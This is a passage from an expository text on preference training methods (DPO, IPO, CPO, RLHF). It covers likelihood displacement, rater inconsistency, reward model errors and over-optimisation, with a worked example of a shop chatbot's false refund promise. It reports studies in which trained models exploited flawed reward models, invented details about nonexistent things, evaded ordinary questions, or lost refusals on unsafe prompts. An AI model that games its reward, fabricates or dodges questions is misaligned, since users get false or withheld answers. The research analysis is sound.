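Suppose that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt both start with a probability of 0.10. Training lowers the preferred response's probability to 0.05 and the rejected one's to 0.001, so the ratio between them rises from 1 to 50. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.020. But the total probability of the two responses also falls, from 0.200 to 0.051, and the remaining 0.149 moves to outputs that nobody compared.

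The loss would be the same if the probability of the preferred response had risen to 0.50 and that of the rejected one had fallen to 0.01. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be just as low when both responses become rarer as when the developer gets the intended outcome.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss falls. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

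To rule out complicated causes, the researchers trained three small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. The shift in probability was more often harmless when the two answers had opposite meanings. For example, when the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

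Training can make the preferred response less probable, even though the gradient contains a term that pushes its probability up. If a model stored a separate adjustable score for each response, a small training step would always make the preferred response more probable. A language model instead computes a token's score by taking the dot product of a vector for the token and a vector for the text so far. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

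To see how this can go wrong, suppose each vector has two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic it is. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 2) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −2), which points away from both emphasis and negativity. Moving the text's vector by this amount changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −7 and of "Yes" by +2. If the three words started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they now have 0.135, 0.00005 and 0.865. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

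For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, called CHES, from the model's internal vectors. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$, and in theory a higher score means more displacement. To test this, they trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. A simple count of differences in the text did not predict displacement.

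In their most worrying experiment, they had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two replies to unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, so a separate reward model decided which was better. The training was meant only to make the models refuse unsafe prompts, and every pair with a refusal and a harmful reply favoured the refusal. Yet after DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on new prompts.

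Refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. They point out that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases. The models were small and the data consisted largely of near-duplicates, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But a developer who wants to teach the shop's chatbot to refuse kindly would naturally collect many pairs of a kind and a curt refusal, and pairs like these caused the fall in refusals.

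### Unanimous labels and IPO

Azar and colleagues raised a different objection, about what happens when people almost always agree. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, summarise it as a tendency of DPO to overfit when preferences are deterministic. If people choose $y_w$ with probability $p$, DPO's loss is lowest when

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

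As $p$ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit. If everyone prefers $y_w$, the loss keeps falling as the probability of $y_l$ approaches zero, however large β is. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy then no longer limits the optimum for that pair.

Preference datasets often record perfect agreement, which is rare among people. Hu and colleagues describe public datasets with two responses and a single label for each prompt, so the recorded preference is 100% to 0% even if half of all readers would have chosen the other response. With a separate reward model, regularisation and early stopping keep its scores finite, and the KL penalty then counteracts them during reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same numbers for both reward and policy, so overfitting the labels directly changes the policy.

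Azar and colleagues' alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It keeps the RLHF objective but uses a different reward, the probability that people prefer a response to a random one from the reference policy. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot demand an infinite change. As Hu and colleagues show, one can again optimise the policy directly, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2 \right]$$

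The squared error penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small. For one isolated pair at β = 1, the best ratio of preferred to rejected responses grows by these factors relative to the reference policy:

| Share of people who prefer $y_w$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.49 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.65 |

IPO therefore restores the restraint, but it does not control where the probability goes. Its loss also depends only on the ratio, so in the earlier example, where both responses became less probable, the loss would be almost exactly zero at β = 0.128. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their single-token experiments with IPO. In tests by Yang and colleagues, IPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4%, below DPO's 25.1%.

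DPO and IPO also apply the same penalty strength to every prompt. Hu and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call relatively mild, that this forces a trade-off. Their ideal is a policy whose probabilities are proportional to people's preferences. If training moves the policy closer to this ideal on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it must move the policy further from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy already matched it.

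Suppose the reference policy chooses between the two refusals and gives the kind one 73% of the time, and 73% of people prefer it. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the existing odds by the odds in the labels, which raises the share to 88%. RLHF would do the same because it has the same optimum. This is a fault if the developer wants the model to match the spread of people's preferences, but not if the aim is to favour the most popular answer.

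### Responses the data do not cover

DPO and PPO differ most in how they treat responses outside the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The preference data compares only the first two, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO can reach its lowest possible loss with a policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9. PPO cannot produce this policy, because giving the third response any probability makes the KL penalty infinite. It instead gives the first response every time.

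A softmax reference policy never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. Suppose the first two responses each start at about one half and the third at one in a million. Moving 0.9 of the probability to the third response then gives a KL divergence of about 12.2. At the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the KL penalty is only 0.24 points of reward. PPO would also favour that policy over one that always gives the first response if the reward model scored the third about a quarter of a point higher than the first. PPO is protected mostly because it samples the third response once that response becomes common, and the reward model then scores it. This protection fails if the reward model's score is wrong.

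Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that generalises the difference. A dataset has global coverage if every policy's likely responses are reasonably likely under the process that produced the data. It has partial coverage if this holds for the best policy's responses. According to the theorem, methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, whereas online reinforcement learning, which generates new responses during training, needs only partial coverage.

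No collection of preference pairs comes close to covering everything a language model could write, so the stronger requirement is unrealistic. DPO's loss alone therefore cannot support a guarantee about responses outside the training pairs. DPO may still work on those responses, because a network generalises from the pairs it was trained on, as the results on summaries show.

Raheja and Pochhi describe an intermediate method in which the developer trains with DPO on the fixed dataset but measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. In another intermediate method, iterative DPO, the developer repeatedly generates responses with the latest policy, collects new preferences and trains again. This resembles the continuing feedback of Christiano and colleagues. It gives people or an AI grader a chance to mark down a false promise that has become more common, but it is less simple than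 ordinary DPO.

### A reference policy that favours the rejected answer

Even for the pairs in the dataset, a falling loss does not show that the model has come to favour the preferred response. Yang and colleagues study this with the quantity $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. For the best RLHF policy,

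$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the first term can outweigh the second. The chatbot's reference policy gives the curt refusal a probability of 0.70 and the kind one 0.29, so $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is −0.88. $\Delta r$ is 1. At β = 1, the best policy has a $\delta$ of 0.12 and narrowly favours the kind refusal. At β = 10, its $\delta$ is −0.78 and it still favours the curt one.

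Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data. Their equations do not seem to support the "only if". When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's loss is lowest at the $\delta_{\pi^*}$ above, whether it is positive or negative. In the example at β = 10, both methods would leave the curt refusal more probable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also produces such a policy, but regard it as the correct balance between reward and penalty.

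Their practical warning does hold. DPO measures improvement relative to the reference policy, so the loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. The gradient may also weaken before the policy starts to favour the preferred response. Log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 50. If $\delta$ starts at −50 and β is 0.1, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two responses are equally probable. A developer who watches only the loss would not notice if training stopped before then.

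As a remedy, they propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds the average $\delta_\pi$ over the dataset, multiplied by a strength γ, to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes DPO's loss with a margin that the preferred response must exceed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) - \gamma\left( \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right) \right]$$

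With a large enough γ, the optimal policy provably favours the preferred response in every pair of the dataset. Choosing γ may be awkward because a long reply can have a probability below one in a billion, and the inverse of that probability makes the margin enormous unless γ is tiny.

A second version, E-CPOC, starts from an RLHF objective that requires $\delta_\pi$ to exceed a chosen minimum for every pair. Its guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the comparisons are independent samples, that the network can come close to the target, and that training ends near the best policy the network can represent.

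On Arena-Hard, CPO's win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adds a fixed margin. The 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 1.5 percentage points higher than DPO's.

Both remedies constrain only the order of two responses. A policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.001 has a positive $\delta$, even though it gives most of its probability to other responses. If the preferred response is a false promise, the constraint makes the model favour that promise.

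### Ranking errors and statistical consistency

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether minimising a loss such as DPO's leads to correct rankings. The ranking error is the share of pairs that a model puts in the wrong order. It is hard to optimise because it jumps between 0 and 1 for each pair, so developers minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In statistics, a surrogate is consistent if bringing it close to its minimum also brings the true error close to its minimum. Consistency in this sense is a property of a loss function and is unrelated to whether a chatbot gives the same answer to two wordings of a question.

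Mohri and Zhong's negative result concerns the set of scoring functions a model can represent. They assume that, for any single pair, the set includes a function that ranks it correctly, and that the set also includes the function that gives every response the same score. They also assume that, for any small positive number ε, some pair has scores that differ by less than ε under every function in the set. They call this last property equicontinuity, in a weaker sense than usual, and expect it to hold for near-synonyms. Under these assumptions, no bound based on how close the surrogate loss is to its minimum can guarantee a ranking error below 100%.

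The proof uses a dataset with a single such pair. Let ε be 0.001 and β be 1. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.6931, and no model in the set can get below 0.6926, so this model is within 0.0005 of the best possible loss. But the paper's definition of ranking error breaks ties in favour of the first response. If people prefer the second, this model has a ranking error of 100%, while the best model has an error of zero. The result doesn't depend on the tie rule, since a model that scored the wrong response very slightly higher would have almost the same loss.

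Here the loss approaches its best achievable value, which is not necessarily zero. Mohri and Zhong's plain-language summary of *Mind the Gap* is easy to misread on this point. They write that a model can seem to perform perfectly on the surrogate while ranking responses incorrectly. At β = 1, every wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4% of the pairs can be in the wrong order.

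With real preferences, the loss usually cannot get that low because people disagree. If every pair split people 73 to 27, even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.58. By the same calculation, a model with that loss could be wrong on up to 84% of the labels. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect model, is then more informative, and the theorem limits what one can conclude from it.

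Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving DPO's loss to zero on a finite dataset eliminates ranking errors if the labels never contradict each other, some setting of the model ranks every pair correctly, and the model can scale up its scores without limit. These assumptions may suit a training set with one label per pair, but the result doesn't cover new pairs or disagreement between people. These are also the conditions under which Azar and colleagues object that the KL penalty becomes ineffective.

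For the general case, Mohri and Zhong recommend a margin. If every function in the set gave the two responses in every pair scores at least γ apart, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess DPO loss divided by βγ, leaving aside corrections for what the model cannot represent. No continuous network can meet this condition if its preference between two responses changes with the prompt, because the difference between their scores must then pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss, which leaves an extra error term for pairs on which the model cannot achieve the margin.

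A fixed margin would force the model to separate answers that mean the same thing. SA-DPO instead uses a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning, and its answers reportedly won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. How well this works for a rule depends on how the developer measures differences in meaning. "We accept returns within 30 days" and "We accept returns within 60 days" differ only in the number of days, so a general measure of similarity might assign them a small margin, although only one states the shop's policy.

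## How far the learned reward matches what people want

In the example, the reward model gave the shop chatbot's false promise a score of −3. Suppose it gives the promise +3 instead, more than the curt refusal (1) or the kind one (2). At β = 1, the promise then has a weight of 0.01 × e³ = 0.201 out of a total of 4.246, so its probability is 0.047. Training with the wrong score therefore increases the false promise from one reply in 100 to about one in 21, whereas training with the correct score reduced it to about one in 8,000.

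A learned reward can differ from what people want because of any of these gaps:

- A person's judgement may differ from their considered preference. Someone who likes the promise might reject it after reading the shop's policy.
- One person's preferences may differ from those of a group, whose members may also disagree with each other.
- The fitted reward may differ from what the labels express, since many reward functions agree with the same comparisons about equally well.
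- The reward may be accurate on the outputs people labelled but wrong on the outputs that optimisation finds.

### Ratings that change on a second look

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people's ratings express stable preferences. They draw on a long line of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. When asked again months later, these people can give answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Others form a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out, so rewording the question can change their answer.

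Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the scores each person gave to similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

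PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The overall rate for PRISM is unclear. The paper gives 20% in its main text and 55% in an appendix that uses a far larger set of pairs, and does not explain the difference.

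Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unreliable raters affect the final labels. They measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. According to the main text, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

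The appendix gives different numbers. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The total, 28, would be close to 18.6% of 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine the two. If it does, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

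The measure of consistency is also questionable, because a careful rater who separates harmless questions about privacy from serious ones will give varied scores within that theme, while someone who rates everything near the top of the scale has little room to vary. The result therefore shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the stricter raters are right. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, adds that its raters were all based in the United States and judged prompts in English, not model responses.

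Both datasets use numerical scores, whereas most preference training uses comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues found people make more consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are more concerned about value-laden questions, such as whether a neutral answer about a controversial figure is balanced or evasive. They also argue that the inconsistencies were not merely due to careless raters, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of them.

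Even a perfectly consistent rater can be misinformed. One who hasn't seen the shop's policy may prefer the false promise every time, in every wording. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar limit of their tests. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while measuring different things.

### One reward for people who disagree

RLHF usually fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction this can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that users choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

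$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(k\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$$

The number $k$ determines how reliably choices follow utilities. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) Distortion compares the best average utility that any policy could achieve within a given KL distance of the reference policy with the average utility of the policy that a training method produces:

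$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{all cases}}\; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A method's distortion is the maximum ratio between the average utility people could have had and the average utility the method gives them. The maximum is taken over all possible populations, reference policies and KL limits, and assumes the method can use unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

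Suppose 19% of the shop's customers need step-by-step instructions for descaling a kettle. To them, the instructions are worth 1 and a short answer is worth 0. The other 81% slightly prefer the short answer, which is worth 0.1 to them, while the instructions are worth 0. At $k = 5$, the short answer wins 50.5% of the comparisons, but its average utility is 0.081, compared with 0.19 for the instructions.

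The comparisons hide this because the logistic curve flattens out. When the difference in utility grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the probability of choosing the better answer rises only from 0.62 to 0.99. With many comparisons from each customer, a developer could estimate how strongly each one feels. With one comparison each, the results would look the same as if everyone very slightly preferred the short answer.

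Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $k = 5$, this is 2.53. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4, and for large $k$ it is at least about $k$, twice the unavoidable amount. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, it can be unlimited even for a fixed $k$. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in this setting, so the same results apply to it.

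The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. The proof uses three responses, and most of the comparisons involve a popular one that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits these comparisons well but puts the other two responses, which are rarely compared with each other, in the wrong order. The KL constraint keeps the popular response rare, so the trained policy favours the worse of the other two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Their results are worst cases and don't show how much utility RLHF loses in practice.

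They find that Nash learning from human feedback does better. This method treats training as a game between two policies, in which each is rewarded for producing the response that people prefer. The goal is a policy that wins at least half of the comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. Its distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL constraint.

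The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $U$ be the average utility of a response, $L = 1/4$ and $\ell = (\sigma(k) - 1/2)/k$. For any two responses, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ satisfies

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; k\,\big(L\,U(y) - \ell\,U(y')\big)$$

Now let $y$ come from the Nash policy and $y'$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least $\ell/L$ times the highest possible, so its distortion is at most $L/\ell$, the minimum given above.

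This guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a minority may still do badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to every group in a list, including overlapping groups, by letting the policy respond differently to different users. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires information about which groups a user belongs to, and choosing between four coffees is far simpler than choosing between all possible texts.

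All of these guarantees concern how much people like the responses, so none of them rules out a false promise that customers like.

### Equal accuracy, different faults

Developers usually check a reward model by testing how many new comparisons it predicts correctly, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. But two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained small reward models, including one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, on comparisons from a single pool, labelled by larger reward models that stood in for people. They gave the Qwen model fewer comparisons to make the two equally accurate, at 79.8% on held-out pairs.

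They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against each reward model and asked the policies about nonexistent studies, laws, novels and companies. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen and Llama policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, respectively. Training against the Qwen reward model raised these rates to 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama reward model lowered them to 17% and 30%, but the policies then left most ordinary factual questions unanswered (67% and 98%, up from 10% and 21%), typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

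The Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest admissions of uncertainty, and the Llama reward model came to favour replies that avoided the question. A developer could not have detected either problem from a single accuracy figure. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had earlier found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a policy against one reward model may not raise the policy's score under another reward model trained on the same data.

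Accuracy can also be high when a reward model's only mistake concerns a rare output. Suppose a developer draws pairs of different replies about the kettle from the reference policy, and only about 5% of the pairs include the false promise. A reward model that scores the promise +3 but ranks the two refusals correctly would be right about 95% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a reward tracks quality well before training but is highest for a rare, poor output.

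### Over-optimisation

A policy trained against an imperfect reward tends to improve at first and then get worse, while its reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the paper replaced them with scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it called the gold reward model, and treated those scores as the truth.

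The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score, where $a$ and $c$ are constants that differ between the two methods:

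$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. With best-of-N sampling, the score peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to zero at $d = a/c$. Since KL is the square of $d$, the peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the score returns to zero. For PPO, the corresponding figure is about 14%. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

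Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy as those of smaller policies. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a useful measure only within one method.

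The three replies about the kettle produce the same rise and fall. In this table, the learned reward gives the false promise +3, and its true quality is −3:

| | Probability of false promise | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.010 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| β = 10 | 0.012 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| β = 1 | 0.047 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.161 | 1.95 | 0.99 |
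| β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 3.00 | −2.99 |

At first, training mostly replaces curt refusals with kind ones, which improves average quality. As the penalty weakens further, the false promise becomes the dominant output. At β = 1, average quality is still higher than before training, even though false promises are almost five times as common. A developer who stopped training at the peak of true quality would therefore still have made false promises more likely, although they are inadmissible.

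Direct preference methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for PPO also fits these methods' results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and mostly trained without a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues provide a more recent test, with a penalty and policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how much of the gain in proxy reward lacked a matching gain in gold reward:

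$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model. In one run, it had risen from 7% at step 50. But the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the gold score did fall slightly in a run with a weaker penalty. Their models are small, so the percentages may not apply to the largest systems. In both studies, the gold score itself comes from a model, so neither study measures errors in people's own judgements.

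### When a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without it, but no better gold scores. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases a small KL divergence gives no protection against errors in the learned reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an output and $X$ is the error. The result depends on how often the reference policy produces outputs with extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than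 any exponential as $t$ grows, so extreme values are not very rare.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct such a policy, take all the outputs with rewards above some large number $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of the outputs now earns at least $t$. The KL divergence is roughly

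$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

Suppose $P(U>t)$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed, and $c$ is 10. At $t = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence is about 0.15. At $t$ = 1 million, the divergence is about 0.0003 for the same gain in reward. The policy has then changed only one output in 100,000, so if true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes. If $P(U>t)$ is instead $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the divergence stays near 10 however large $t$ is.

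The penalty can work as intended when the reward's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average quality of the best policy grow without limit. Optimising the reward then still selects for real quality, even though the reward is wrong about individual outputs.

To find out which case is more realistic, they examined two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text appeared light-tailed, as did most of the scores for random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The best of these was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This search covered only a small part of all possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently,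 although a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which light tails don't explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in Gao's reward models depended on quality. The errors in the kettle example also depend on quality. Its rewards are bounded and the scores for both refusals are exact, but the score for the worst reply is off by 6 points. A strong penalty limits the damage, since at β = 10 the false promise has a probability of only 0.012. But the probability of the kind refusal then rises only from 0.29 to 0.31, so the developer gives up most of the improvement.

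### Fresh labels, ensembles and more careful rating

One remedy is to keep collecting labels while the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did for games and robots. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on a small language model. In each of four rounds, they sampled new responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold reward model, and trained a new reward model and policy.

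Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third. A small amount remained after the fourth round with every method tried. Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Starting each policy afresh from the fine-tuned model was also safer, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from its mistakes.

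Wang and colleagues checked responses during training instead. For a random share of responses, they replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had been much too generous. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected penalty the same. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks. In practice, these checks would require a trustworthy judge.

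Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30%, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

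When labels were noisy, the two more cautious rules prevented over-optimisation with best-of-N sampling, but the average did not always do so. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy performed noticeably worse.

In the kettle example, the rule for combining reward models affects how common the false promise becomes. Suppose five reward models agree on the refusals' scores, but four give the false promise +3 and one gives it −3. Their average is 1.8, so at β = 1 the promise still becomes more common, with a probability of 0.015. Using the lowest score reduces this probability to 0.000123. But if all five give it +3, no rule for combining them helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors and concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Ensembles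 did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but even those ensembles' members shared some errors.

Neither ensembles nor larger reward models can correct labels that express the wrong judgement. To address this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, varying their wording and changing the order of the responses, then giving less weight to answers that change. They argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative, but leave open whether filtering or weighting the ratings produces a better reward model.

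There is better evidence that training and supervising raters makes them agree more with the researchers, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements of summaries. The labels then reflect more accurately what the researchers want, which may differ from what users want.

Written criteria can give raters information they lack. Raters with the refund policy in front of them could recognise the false promise, whatever its tone. But the reward model must still learn the distinction from their labels, and it may learn something broader. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened when InstructGPT learned to hedge. If the language model rarely makes the false promise, even well-informed raters will seldom see it.

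## Why well-rated answers can still be inconsistent

Even if a reward model gave every answer the same score that well-informed people would, the trained chatbot could still treat similar customers differently. Pres and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. RLHF scores each answer separately, so it doesn't measure whether answers to different prompts are consistent with each other.

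Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt. Neither the RLHF objective nor DPO's loss contains a term for whether answers to different prompts are consistent with each other.

### Scoring several answers together

Suppose the shop's policy doesn't mention kettles returned without their box. The chatbot can offer an exchange or store credit, and people rate the two offers equally, but the shop wants every customer to get the same offer. Customers word the question in two ways. Let $a$ be the score for the exchange under the first wording and $b$ its score under the second, and let store credit score zero under both.

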